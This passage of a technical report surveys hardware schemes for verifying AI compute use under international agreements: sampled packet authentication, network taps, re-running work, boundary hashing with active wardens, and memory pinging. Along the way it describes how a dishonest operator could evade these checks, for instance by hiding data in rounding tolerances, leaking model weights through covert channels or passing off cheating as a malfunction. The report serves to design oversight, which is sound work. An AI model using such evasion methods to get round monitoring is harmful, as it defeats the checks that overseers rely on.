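A genuine tag looks like a random number to anyone without the key, so a random number can serve as a dummy. Trusted hardware has to produce the dummies, because a NIC that made them could distinguish them from genuine tags. At 16 bytes per packet, a 100 GB/s link needs 390 MB/s of dummy tags. The compact AES core described earlier produces only 291 MB/s, but a core that completes one AES block per cycle would spend 12 per cent of its time on them. The tags also use as much of the link's bandwidth as full authentication would.

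The module's behaviour could also reveal which packets it selects. If its cipher circuit ran only for those packets, its power draw would show a pattern, so Petrie and Aarne expect that the circuit would have to run all the time. Sampling therefore allows a smaller circuit, but the circuit couldn't be switched off between samples to save energy.

Timing is a similar problem because the compact core takes 14 microseconds to authenticate a packet, and another 344 packets leave in that time. Genuine tags therefore have to follow their packets after a delay, and the dummy tags need the same delay. If N is about 1,000, roughly one in six selected packets arrives before the core has finished the previous one. Petrie and Aarne suggest skipping tags that fall too close together and cutting the data into packets of nearly equal size.

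Petrie and Aarne propose that the system respond to a bad tag with a partly random slowdown, which makes the cause harder to identify. If the system stopped the link at once, an attacker could sacrifice one device to learn which alterations get through.

The protocol doesn't keep the data secret, though it can run alongside the network's existing encryption. It also fails if an attacker compromises a receiver, because the receiver holds the seed and can tell the dummies from the genuine tags.

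### The chance of catching a violation

Suppose the receiver checks each packet with probability p and an attacker alters k packets. Each altered packet escapes with probability 1 − p, so the chance of catching at least one is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the receiver checks one packet in 1,000, a single altered packet goes undetected 99.9 per cent of the time. With 2,995 altered packets, the chance of catching at least one reaches 95 per cent. The table applies the formula to a 100 GB/s link.

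| Packets checked | Data the module processes | Chance of catching one altered packet | Altered packets for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 GB/s | 10% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 GB/s | 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 MB/s | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 MB/s | 0.01% | 29,956 |

The compact AES core can keep up with only the sampling rates in the last two rows of the table. If a fraction p of packets is checked, an attacker who alters 3/p packets has about a 95 per cent chance of being caught, however much unaltered traffic surrounds them. When one packet in 1,000 is checked, that is 3,000 packets, or 12 MB of data, which the link carries in about an eighth of a millisecond.

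In these examples, p is the fraction of packets that the receiver checks. If the sender puts genuine tags on one packet in 1,000 and the receiver checks half of those tags, p is one in 2,000, and the attacker can alter twice as many packets at the same risk of detection.

The formula assumes that each packet is chosen independently. Petrie and Aarne's scheme, which leaves random gaps between chosen packets, detects an unbroken run of alterations somewhat sooner. With gaps of 0 to 1,998 packets, and a receiver that checks every genuine tag, about 1,550 altered packets in a row give a 95 per cent chance of detection, and 1,999 in a row make it certain. An attacker could lower the chance of detection by spreading the alterations out.

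Sampling works well against violations that need a lot of data. Suppose a prover secretly joins two clusters by replacing some of the permitted traffic with gradients from outside. In Scher and Thiergart's example, each pod exchanges 810 GB of gradients at a time. Even after hundredfold compression, each exchange would replace about two million packets, and the receiver would check around 2,000 of them. Replacing a large model or a training dataset with another would be just as easy to detect.

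Other violations fit in one packet. An attacker might lower an operation count, extend a permission's expiry time, or change a program's description. Repeating the violation raises the risk of being caught, but slowly. An attacker who altered one packet a day would have a 31 per cent chance of being caught within a year.

Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest marking some blocks as high priority, such as those that carry operation counts or describe the computation, and always authenticating them. Authenticating a thousand such packets per second would take only 1.4 per cent of the reference module's clock cycles. Long records take more time. An operation log covering 100,000 accelerators is about 2.8 MB, and the compact core needs 10 milliseconds to authenticate it, which is too slow if the accelerators attach the log to every message. The priority mark also needs protection, or an attacker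 could relabel a critical message as an ordinary one. The interlocks could prevent this by reserving particular packet numbers for critical messages.

Even with these measures, Petrie and Aarne regard sampling as a compromise. They say that uncertainty about which data is authentic makes a system's guarantees much harder to reason about.

### Recording a sample with network taps

Authentication shows that nobody changed a packet in transit, but not what work produced it. To check the work, a verifier needs to examine the packet's contents. Baker and colleagues outline a protocol in which network taps record random samples of everything that enters or leaves the accelerators, including the kernels they receive. Chips that both sides have secured then compare the recordings with the declared workload.

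Baker and colleagues consider it very difficult to place the taps close to the accelerator. Tapping the HBM or NVLink connections would mean replacing or modifying some of the most advanced parts of the system. NVLink is also proprietary, and the HBM shares a package with the accelerator.

Traffic between servers or racks is easier to tap, at a network interface card (NIC), an InfiniBand connection (a common type of data-centre network) or a switch. Data rates there are lower, specifications are more open, and parts are more modular. But less of the work is visible, so Baker and colleagues think such taps may be more useful as a supplement to re-running parts of the work than as an independent guarantee.

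Recording everything would fill storage very quickly. Baker and colleagues estimate that one tap would fill a 1 TB drive in roughly 0.1 to 10 seconds, which implies data rates between 10 TB/s and 100 GB/s. The higher rate is faster than the H100's memory but slower than Rubin's. Even at the lower rate, one tap would record 8.6 petabytes a day.

Keeping one packet in 1,000 reduces this to 8.6 TB a day. At the $90 that Baker and colleagues give for a 2 TB drive, storing a month of recordings from one tap would take 130 drives and cost about $11,700, or 39 per cent of the $30,000 they give for an H100. If the tap kept one packet in 100,000, a month of recordings would fit on two drives. It would then have a 95 per cent chance of recording some of the incriminating data if the prover sent about 1.2 GB of it, and a large hidden training run would send far more than that.

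A tap meant to support re-running should record whole units of work, or everything that passes in a short, randomly timed interval. If a calculation takes its input from one packet and puts its result in another, a tap that selects each packet independently with probability 1 in 1,000 will record both only once in a million times. Most calculations involve many more than two packets. One millisecond of traffic at 100 GB/s is 100 MB, which the reference module could copy from a buffer in an eighth of a second.

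Analysing the recordings is the least developed part of the proposal, and Baker and colleagues call the problem unsolved. A verifier could work out which kernels and messages the declared code should produce and look for them in the recordings, or it could try to reconstruct the code from the recordings. Scale is another difficulty. The strongest version of the proposal needs a tap for every accelerator, and Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone.

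### The receiver still has to follow the link

Sampling reduces how much data the module analyses, but its receiver must still handle all the incoming traffic at line rate. Before a tap can keep every thousandth packet, its receiver has to recover the bits on every lane, correct transmission errors, find where each packet begins and count the packets it discards. A receiver that looked at only one bit in 1,000 could not find the packets. A mature-node tap therefore faces the same SerDes speed limits as an interlock, even if it analyses almost nothing.

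A fast front end could receive the traffic and pass selected packets to a slow module. However, the front end might substitute harmless data, as could a NIC that fills a buffer.

One defence is to make the front end commit to the data before the module reveals which pieces it will check. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar scheme for stored user data, in which the prover supplies hashes of all the data and the verifier chooses from the hashes without seeing the contents. If a front end hashed the traffic in 1 MB pieces, the module would receive 100,000 hashes per second, or 3.2 MB/s. Combining them in a hash tree would take about 6.5 per cent of the reference module's clock cycles. The module would then request a few pieces at random and check them against their hashes.

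The prover must not be able to control which data is sampled. Baker and colleagues warn against keeping only the data whose hashes fall in a certain range, because a prover could make tiny changes to the data until each hash fell where it wanted.

Committing to hashes prevents the front end from swapping the data later, but it could still hash false data from the start. To catch this, the verifier could compare hashes from taps at both ends of a link, preferably with the taps made by different manufacturers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* goes further and proposes hashing all the traffic that enters or leaves a data centre, as the next section describes.

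### Repeating a sample of the work

A verifier can test a declared computation by repeating part of it and comparing the results. For training, Baker and colleagues describe re-running the steps between two neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model). For inference, the verifier re-runs a random sample of prompts. It can also re-run individual kernels that a tap has recorded, which helps confirm that the accelerator's instructions do what the manufacturer claims.

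The detection formula applies here too, with k as the number of false segments, so a random check can easily miss a prover who falsifies only a few. For example, a prover could present records from several training runs as one continuous run. Every segment would be genuine except where two runs meet. With 1,000 segments and one such join, re-running ten segments at random would find the join only 1 per cent of the time.

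To find these joins, Baker and colleagues recommend running tests on every segment that take little compute compared with training. One test checks for a sudden jump in the model's parameters between checkpoints. Another checks whether the model has partly memorised the data it supposedly saw most recently. But the reference module would need 34 minutes just to read two checkpoints of Llama 3.1, whose parameters take up about 810 GB, so a trusted cluster of ordinary accelerators should run these tests.

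A prover could also write misleading code. If the supposed training program just copies precomputed values into the model, re-running it will reproduce those values. The verifier therefore has to check the code as well as the results.

Smaller checks could run beside the accelerator. In one of Petrie and Aarne's designs, the developer declares each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and the data it uses. The module then recalculates a random part of the result.

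Even the reference module could do a little of this. In a multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, each number in the result depends on one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. With 8-bit inputs, rechecking one number means reading 8,192 bytes and doing 4,096 multiplications and additions. If the module had a circuit that did one multiplication and one addition per cycle, it could recheck about 48,800 numbers per second, using half its bus bandwidth.

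An accelerator running at 10¹⁵ operations per second completes around 7,300 of these matrix multiplications every second, so the module would check only one number in 2.5 million, or six or seven from each multiplication. If the prover skips a multiplication and makes up the result, nearly every number in it will be wrong, and checking any one of those is enough to detect the fake. The module would almost certainly miss a change to a single number, but it would catch nearly all faked multiplications, even if the prover faked only one in 10,000, or about one every 1.4 seconds.

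Petrie and Aarne note that badly timed checks could create vulnerabilities, and that results are hard to verify if they depend on something inside the accelerator that the module can't read. Even if the results are correct, the accelerator may have done other work, so the verifier still needs compute accounting to look for it.

### A 28 nm chip as the checker

Petrie and Aarne would like the monitoring processor to do much more than these spot checks. They aim for it to recheck one of the 192 compute units (streaming multiprocessors) on a chip from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which came between the H100 and Rubin. They add that a less capable processor could also work.

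Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) suggests that a 28 nm chip could do this much arithmetic. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) gives the TPU's peak as 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The values in the Blackwell column are approximate, uncited figures for a whole chip, divided by 192.

| | First TPU | One Blackwell compute unit |
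|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 92 trillion, integer | 23 trillion |
| 16-bit operations per second | 23 trillion, integer | 12 trillion, floating-point |
| Memory bandwidth | 34 GB/s | 42 GB/s |

The TPU's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is four times the compute unit's. But its memory is slow for a chip with so many multipliers, so it reaches that peak only if it uses each byte of a model's weights in about 1,350 multiply-and-add steps. Jouppi and colleagues measured six of Google's own applications, which ran at 2.8 to 86 trillion operations per second. Only one of the six exceeded the compute unit's peak of 23 trillion, although the compute unit would not always reach that peak either.

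The TPU could have used faster memory while being made on the same process. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the memory then used on graphics cards would have given it more than five times the bandwidth, with a die about 10 per cent larger.

A checker also has to obtain the accelerator's data. The TPU would need 2.1 MB of input to recheck a 256 × 256 section of the matrix multiplication above. That input takes 131 microseconds to arrive over the TPU's 16 GB/s PCIe connection, while the calculation takes 6 microseconds. Rechecking the whole multiplication keeps the chip busier, since the inputs take 2.1 milliseconds to arrive and the calculation takes 1.5 milliseconds. A checker like the TPU should therefore verify a few large operations completely, while the reference module is better suited to checking scattered numbers.

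Some features of the TPU would appeal to an inspector. Its 65,536 multipliers are identical, its control circuits take up only 2 per cent of the die, and it has about a dozen instructions. It lacks the caches and other devices that ordinary processors use to guess what a program will need next. Google designed, built and installed it in 15 months.

But it is far larger than the reference module. Its die could be up to 331 mm², and it uses about 40 watts when busy, or 3 per cent of the 1,200 watts that Petrie and Aarne give for a Blackwell B200. It is also made on the 28 nm process, which was the hardest to inspect in Dorschel and colleagues' study.

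Chips made on older processes would be much slower than one Blackwell compute unit. If a multiplier's area grows with the square of the nominal node size, about 3,000 multipliers would fit at 130 nm in the space the TPU uses for its own. At 200 MHz they would perform 1.2 trillion operations per second, or 5 per cent of what the Blackwell unit can do. At 180 nm, the figure falls to about 3 per cent.

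### Matching the accelerator's arithmetic

Besides being fast enough, the checker must use the same kind of numbers as the accelerator. The TPU works with integers, which suited the trained models that Google was running. But Jouppi and colleagues wrote in 2017 that virtually all training used floating-point numbers, which store a limited number of digits together with a scale.

According to Jouppi and colleagues, a 16-bit floating-point multiplier takes up six times the area of an 8-bit integer multiplier, and a floating-point adder takes up 38 times the area of an integer adder. Counting only the multipliers, a floating-point version of the TPU's matrix unit could have performed about 15 trillion operations per second in the same area. With the adders included, the figure would probably fall below the compute unit's 12 trillion.

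Two correctly working chips can also get different answers from the same floating-point calculation, because rounding makes the result depend on the order of the steps. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. GPUs often add numbers in whatever order their parallel threads finish, so even the same chip may get different results when it repeats a calculation.

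Baker and colleagues list several causes of mismatches in inference and a remedy for each:

- If the program makes random choices, the prover records the random seeds so that the verifier can reuse them.
- Some models send each input to different parts of the network depending on which other inputs arrive with it. The verifier then has to re-run the whole batch.
- Integers avoid the problem of rounding in a different order, provided that both sides handle overflow in a way that doesn't depend on order and use the same rounding rule wherever division occurs.
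- Hardware faults are rare enough that the verifier can repeat any calculation that gives a large discrepancy.

These remedies suit inference better than training, where switching to integers is harder. Google instead trained its first Gemini model on what it called fully deterministic infrastructure, helped by TPUs' predictable operation. A mature-node checker for someone else's accelerator would have to copy that accelerator's number formats, rounding and order of addition, which the manufacturer may not disclose. The checker could imitate the accelerator in software, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times.

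The alternative is to accept small differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that divides training and inference into blocks and records the data at each block's boundaries. A client can re-run any block inside a protected area of a processor. The client uses hashes to confirm that the recorded data is intact, and accepts the recalculated numbers if they fall within a set tolerance. Because each block depends only on its boundary data, several processors can check different blocks at once.

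A tolerance lets a dishonest prover hide some data. If the checker ignored the last bit of every 16-bit number, the prover could use those bits to carry messages, and every sampled calculation would still pass. On a 100 GB/s link full of such numbers, the hidden messages could take up about 6 GB/s, nearly 500 times the 13.1 MB/s that Scher and Thiergart estimate for training over slow connections.

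## Hashing everything that crosses the data-centre boundary

Far less data enters and leaves an AI data centre than moves between the accelerators inside it. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Naci Cankaya and colleagues propose hashing all the data that crosses the data centre's boundary. The verifier keeps the hashes and the prover keeps the data. The verifier can later pick any hash, and the prover must then supply the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The aim is to make it infeasible for a prover to do undeclared work on the site and secretly send out the results.

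### Why the boundary carries so little

Cankaya and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 H100-generation accelerators, all answering users' requests. Each accelerator generates 2,000 tokens per second, and the site sends every token in its own message of about 200 bytes, most of which is overhead. The outgoing traffic comes to 40 GB/s for the whole site, or 400 kB/s per accelerator. Each accelerator's NIC can carry 100 GB/s, which is 250,000 times the per-accelerator figure, because accelerators exchange large amounts of intermediate data that users never receive.

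Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* reaches a similar figure from throughput published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A pod of 256 accelerators would send about 96 MB/s, and a site with 200,000 accelerators about 75 GB/s. These figures cover only user traffic. Software updates, training data, model files and administrators' commands also cross the boundary, and nobody has published measurements of the total. Cankaya therefore calculates the cost for 100 times as much traffic.

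A tap at the boundary misses everything that stays inside, including gradients, memory contents and messages between accelerators. A prover could train a model and store it on the site's own disks without any of it passing the tap. Even taps between groups of accelerators can miss large amounts of computation. Cankaya notes that one of Google's TPU pods can exceed 9,000 accelerators, so a whole frontier training run could finish inside a single pod.

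The scheme deals with hidden work indirectly. A hidden model is of little use to the prover until its weights or answers leave the site. Compute accounting can also limit the time left for hidden work if the declared work nearly fills the site's capacity. Cankaya and colleagues accept that a prover could compute in secret and send out a very short result, and they leave detecting such work to other methods, such as taps on the internal network.

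### From a packet to a challenge

1. A request arrives encrypted, and a computer at the edge of the site decrypts it. The request then passes through a secure gateway, which is the only route to the accelerators.
2. The gateway rewrites parts of each packet's header and controls when the packet leaves.
3. A hashing device that the verifier trusts hashes the contents of the packets in groups of an agreed size.
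4. The hashes travel to the verifier over their own optical fibre. A splitter on that fibre gives the prover a copy.
5. Both sides record when each hash arrives. The prover also stores the original data.
6. Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random. The prover looks up which requests and answers each one covers and sends them to the checking facility.
7. The facility confirms that the data gives the same hash, then re-runs the work to confirm that the declared model produces those answers.

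Each hash is a commitment, because the prover cannot later find different data with the same hash. If the internal traffic is also encrypted, the device hashes the encrypted data and the prover stores the keys.

The splitter is the simplest part. One common type is made by fusing glass fibres together so that light from one passes into both. It has no power supply and no logic, so inspectors have little to examine. Each output is dimmer than the input, however. FoA's *Optical splitter* gives a typical loss of 3.6 decibels for a two-way split, which leaves about 44 per cent of the light on each side. This matters little on the link that carries the hashes, where the data rate is low. Links running at 400 Gb/s have less light to spare, and Corning warns that each ordinary connector can lose another 0.25 to 0.6 decibels. Copper cables, which connect the accelerators within many racks, cannot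 be split this way.

Group size affects both storage and privacy. If the device hashed every packet at the 100,000-accelerator site separately, the verifier would accumulate 200 petabytes of hashes a year. Hashing packets in groups of 100 would reduce this to 2 petabytes. In either case, the prover would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of original data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives for this would cost €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a site.

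Small groups would also let the verifier read the answers. If the rest of a message is predictable, a message containing one token has only about 200,000 possible versions, so the verifier could hash them all and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as those used to mine Bitcoin could recover about seven tokens of ordinary text in a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens per message, or hashing about 100 packets together.

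### Removing the hidden channels

Hashing a packet's contents does not prevent the prover from hiding messages in its header or timing. For example, the computer that opens an internet connection can usually choose a port number for it, so the data centre can hide about 15 bits in each connection it opens.

The gateway therefore includes an active warden, a device that replaces such fields with random values. Anyone who controlled the random values could also use them to send messages, so the two sides generate them together. Each side's device commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the warden combines them with XOR, so neither side can choose the result. The devices prepare these values in advance to avoid delaying packets. The warden must also store each replacement so that replies reach the right place, which takes about 200 bytes per connection.

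The gateway holds packets and releases them on a fixed schedule to remove timing signals. It also converts each packet from light to an electrical signal and sends it out with a new laser. This erases anything hidden in properties of the original light, such as its polarisation. If the gateway collects packets for 10 milliseconds at a time on a 100 Gb/s link, the number of packets in each batch could still carry up to 19 bits, or 1,900 bits per second. The order of the packets could carry far more. Cankaya and colleagues would fix both the order and the number of packets per connection, so that only the opening and closing of connections could carry a signal.

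The largest remaining channel is the model's answers. If the checking facility allows for small rounding differences when it re-runs a request, the prover can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For 200,000 accelerators at full output, that is 40 Mb/s, enough to send out a 1 TB model in 2.3 days. Faking hardware failures would leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

Exact replay would close this channel. The prover would have to record the software version, how it divided the model among accelerators, and which requests it processed together, so the facility could reproduce every bit. Cankaya and colleagues cite DeepSeek's open-source code for its V4 model as evidence that large-scale inference can be fully repeatable. Any software update could change the results, so the facility would need an exact copy of every version the prover had used.

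The gateway does not limit hidden messages going into the data centre, because users can write anything in their requests. It also has to be the only way for data to get out, and accelerators could leak data through radio signals or the power lines, for example. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the US non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes preventing this with a combination of enclosures, sensors, jamming and surprise inspections. The parts would cost an estimated 1 per cent or less of the cluster's price. The aim is to make leaks very slow, since eliminating them is unrealistic. At 1,000 bits per second, leaking a 1 TB model would take about 250 years.

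### Hardware and cost

Cankaya and colleagues would build the gateway from FPGAs. They give a speed of 34 Gb/s for one core computing SHA-3, a newer standard hash function than SHA-256. Twelve such cores would handle about 410 Gb/s, more than the 320 Gb/s of user traffic at the 100,000-accelerator site. Together they would take up 13 per cent of an FPGA costing about $4,000.

For a site with 200,000 accelerators and 100 times the expected traffic, Cankaya estimates that 150 FPGAs and 300 optical transceivers would cost $885,000. This is about 0.01 per cent of Epoch AI's $9.3 billion estimate for Colossus 1, a data centre built by xAI. Cankaya's estimate covers only materials, and leaves out engineering, storage, guards and the checking facility.

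Stock exchanges already use FPGA-based taps to record and time-stamp trades, and other researchers have built an active warden for 100 Gb/s links. But each of those devices has a single trusted owner, and nobody has built the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation ran at only 39 Mb/s. They expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration device.

### Hashing a fast stream on a slow chip

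The reference module's SHA-256 core hashes 197 MB/s. Dividing each data rate by that figure gives the number of cores a mature-node chip would need.

| Traffic | Data rate | SHA-256 cores at 200 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| Pod of 256 accelerators | 0.096 GB/s | 1 |
| 10 Gb/s link, one direction | 1.25 GB/s | 7 |
| 100 Gb/s link, one direction | 12.5 GB/s | 64 |
| Site with 100,000 accelerators | 40 GB/s | 204 |
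| Site with 200,000 accelerators | 75 GB/s | 381 |
| The same site with 100 times the traffic | 7.5 TB/s | about 38,000 |

As with an accelerator's memory, the chip has to split the stream into chunks and give them to its cores in turn. On a 100 Gb/s link, a 65,536-byte chunk arrives every 5.24 microseconds, and one core takes 333 microseconds to hash it. With 64 cores, each core receives a new chunk every 336 microseconds, just after finishing the previous one.

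The chunks in progress take up to 4 MB of memory. Chunks of 4,096 bytes would take only about 270 kB, but the chip would need a sixty-fifth core because padding makes up a larger share of each chunk. With the larger chunks, the chip produces about 191,000 hashes per second, or 6.1 MB/s. It could combine these hashes into trees of 4,096 chunks each and send the verifier 47 roots per second, which would take 12 per cent of one more core's time.

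SHA-3 is faster in hardware. It processes 136 bytes in 24 rounds (uncited), so a core that does one round per cycle at 200 MHz handles about 1.1 GB/s. Twelve such cores could hash the traffic on a 100 Gb/s link.

Either set of cores would fit easily at 28 nm. If a compact SHA-256 core takes 20,000 gates (uncited), 64 cores take about 1.3 million, a quarter of the gates needed to encrypt a 100 GB/s NIC's traffic. The 64 cores would occupy about 0.5 mm² at 28 nm and 11 mm² at 130 nm. A 28 nm chip could also receive the signal, which typically arrives on four lanes of 25 Gb/s (uncited).

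On older processes the lanes are too slow for this, but the parties have more choice of links at the boundary than inside an accelerator. Ordinary network equipment can spread the traffic over many 10 Gb/s links, which even 130 nm chips could probably handle. The 100,000-accelerator site would need at least 32 of these links. If the real traffic were 100 times higher, it would need at least 3,200, and the older processes would be impractical.

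Older programmable logic could also hash this traffic. The 34 Gb/s SHA-3 core ran on a Virtex-7, a 28 nm FPGA (uncited), so three of those cores would be enough for a 100 Gb/s link. FPGAs made at 65 nm had lanes of about 6.5 Gb/s (uncited), which is enough for 10 Gb/s Ethernet if an external chip splits the signal across four lanes. FPGAs are also harder to sabotage, because the manufacturer does not know what circuit the user will load.

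The gateway's other jobs are harder for an old chip than hashing. With 200-byte packets, a full 100 Gb/s link delivers 62.5 million packets per second in each direction. At 200 MHz the chip has 3.2 cycles for each packet, so the warden would have to be a fixed pipeline that works on many packets at once. Holding 10 milliseconds of traffic takes 125 MB of memory, with reads and writes totalling 25 GB/s. A 28 nm chip could do this with external memory chips, but inspectors would then have more parts to check.

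### One small module for each pod

A gateway has less work when fewer accelerators sit behind it. With a pod of 256 accelerators, the reference module's single hash core would be busy about half the time. If every byte crossed the bus three times (into a buffer, to the hash core and out to the network), the traffic would use 288 of the bus's 800 MB/s. At one token per packet, the module would have about 520 cycles for each packet, enough to look up a connection and rewrite a header. Buffering 10 milliseconds of traffic would take about 1 MB.

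With two 1 Gb/s Ethernet ports and enough memory, the reference module could therefore do the gateway's entire job for one pod. A site with 200,000 accelerators would need about 780 modules. Each module would need a second hash core to keep up when its pod loads a new model while serving users.

This arrangement suits inference, where each pod can work alone. Pods that train a model together exchange far too much data for such a port. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which bandwidth limits distinguished training from inference, and describes network taps as a similar but more involved approach. A module at the pod's edge could combine the two approaches, since its port limits the data rate and its hashes commit the prover to whatever passes through.

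### Small trusted devices beside fast untrusted ones

The gateway only collects evidence. Cankaya's 2026 MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes the rest of the system, including the checking facility. The main idea is to separate hardware that must be fast from hardware that must be trustworthy.

To re-run a request, a party would use a fast, untrusted machine, called the executor, and a small trusted device, called the instructor. The instructor gives the executor the model and the request but withholds the prover's claimed answer, so that a compromised executor cannot copy it. The instructor then compares the executor's result with the claimed answer and decides what to release. If each result were 16 kB long, the reference module could read and compare about 24,000 such pairs per second.

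The facility would sit inside the prover's data centre, so that confidential data never leaves the site. It would contain at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Splitters would give every cluster the same inputs, and the verifier's challenges would arrive over a one-way link. Nothing would leave until the clusters agreed on a verdict. If they found no violation, they might release only the hashes they checked. Even a disagreement could leak information, because a compromised device could cause a fault to signal one bit, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

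Earlier work suggests that the trusted part can be small. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, in which a device called a sentry rechecks another processor's calculations before releasing the results. An FPGA prototype of the sentry took only 3,543 lines of hardware code.

Cankaya also considers replacing the facility with zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the prover show mathematically that a declared model produced an answer, without revealing the model or the data. These proofs are still slow to produce. One published system took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, 100 accelerators could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them were valid, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the day's requests broke the rules.

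### Memory pinging

Memory pinging checks what a machine is storing, which a boundary tap cannot detect. The verifier's device requests a randomly chosen piece of data that should be in the machine's memory and times the reply. A late reply suggests that the data was stored elsewhere. The times below come from Cankaya's overview.

| Where the data is | Typical delay | Reference module cycles |
|---|---|---|
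| The same server's memory | 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds | 14 to 40 |
| Another server's memory | 1 to 2 microseconds | 200 to 400 |
| A very fast solid-state disk | 3 to 6 microseconds | 600 to 1,200 |

The reference module can time replies to within 5 nanoseconds. The network hardware adds tens to a few hundred nanoseconds of uncertainty, provided the software is tuned for steady timing. The difference in reply time between local and remote memory should still be visible.

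Pinging takes little data. Suppose the verifier holds the root of a hash tree over Llama 3.1's 810 GB of parameters, divided into 64-byte pieces. Each reply contains one piece and 34 hashes. The module times the piece, and the hashes can follow later. At 1,000 pings per second, the module receives about 1.2 MB/s and spends just over 2 per cent of its hash core's time checking the replies.

A correct reply does not show that the accelerator is using the declared model. That model could be a decoy in the server's ordinary memory, because a probe at the server's network connection probably could not distinguish that memory from HBM. Cankaya mentions earlier research that timed a GPU from inside the same server while a checksum program occupied all the GPU's processors, but the GPU cannot do other work during such a test.

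In a more drastic test, the verifier fills all the memory with random data, leaving no room for a hidden model, then pings random locations to confirm that the data is there. The module could generate the data by running AES with a secret key and recalculate any 64-byte piece in 44 cycles, so it would not need to store a copy. The compact AES core would take 4.6 minutes to fill an H100's 80 GB and 16.5 minutes to fill Rubin's 288 GB. If the prover kept 1 per cent of the memory for itself, 300 pings would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting this.

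Filling a whole pod with random data through its gateway is slower. The HBM of 256 H100s holds about 20 TB, which takes 27 minutes to send over a 100 Gb/s link but 45 hours over a 1 Gb/s port. Cankaya expects filling a pod's memory to take tens of minutes and filling its disks to take hours. The accelerators cannot do useful work during this time. The pod must also be cut off from other servers, or the prover could store the random data on them. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

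### Doing without a chip that both sides trust

Both designs avoid the need for a jointly trusted chip. Each side relies on its own devices and checks the other side's.

| Device | Who relies on it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing device | verifier | the prover receives a copy of every hash and recalculates it |
| Device that re-times the hashes | prover | the verifier's hashing device receives a copy of the output and compares it with what it sent |
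| Random-number devices | one for each side | each side commits to its number before seeing the other's |
| Clusters in the checking facility | one for each side and one for a third party | the verdicts must match before anything leaves |

Cankaya argues for this approach on the grounds that trust in chips is too hard to establish. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya therefore recommends giving very low priority to general-purpose processors and accelerators that two rivals could both trust.

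This seriously challenges the case for mature-node modules. If the verifier can use a modern chip from its own factory, and the prover can check everything the chip sends out, nobody needs to inspect the chip's transistors and the speed gap largely disappears.

However, the argument depends on each state having a suitable chip of its own. The overview treats any chip that a state did not make domestically as untrusted, even after inspection. Few states can make leading-edge chips. A state that can only make chips at 28 or 65 nm would still need a mature-node hashing chip, and would need either a third state's help or much more time to re-run large models.

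Both sides also have to trust the splitters, the wiring and the physical security of the site. The verifier's hashing device handles readable customer data inside the prover's building, so the prover must be sure the device contains no hidden transmitter. A chip that both sides had inspected would reduce that risk.

A jointly trusted chip would also help settle disputes. If the prover's hash differed from the verifier's, this third device could show which was correct. Without it, both sides would know that something was wrong but not whose device caused it. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem and leaves open how to resolve it. A prover could exploit the uncertainty by passing off cheating as a malfunction, while a verifier that treated every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement.

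Agreements between many states would benefit more. If 16 states each wanted their own device on a fibre, a 16-way splitter would typically leave each device with 5 per cent of the light, according to FoA's figures. The gateway could make electronic copies instead, but every state would have to trust it to copy accurately. One chip that they had all inspected would avoid the problem.

Joint trust in a device matters most when it has to control the accelerator as well as observe it. Two parties can each calculate a hash and compare the results, but it is harder to give each of them an off-switch. The verifier could shut down lawful work if either switch can stop the accelerators, and the prover could block a shutdown if both parties must agree. A jointly trusted module could apply fixed rules that neither side can change alone.

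Hashing this traffic may not need a complicated chip. A hash core has about 20,000 gates, which makes it much closer in complexity to the simple devices that arms-control researchers managed to build than to a general-purpose processor. The parties could install a jointly inspected mature-node hashing chip beside a faster one from each party, and investigate whenever the three outputs differed.
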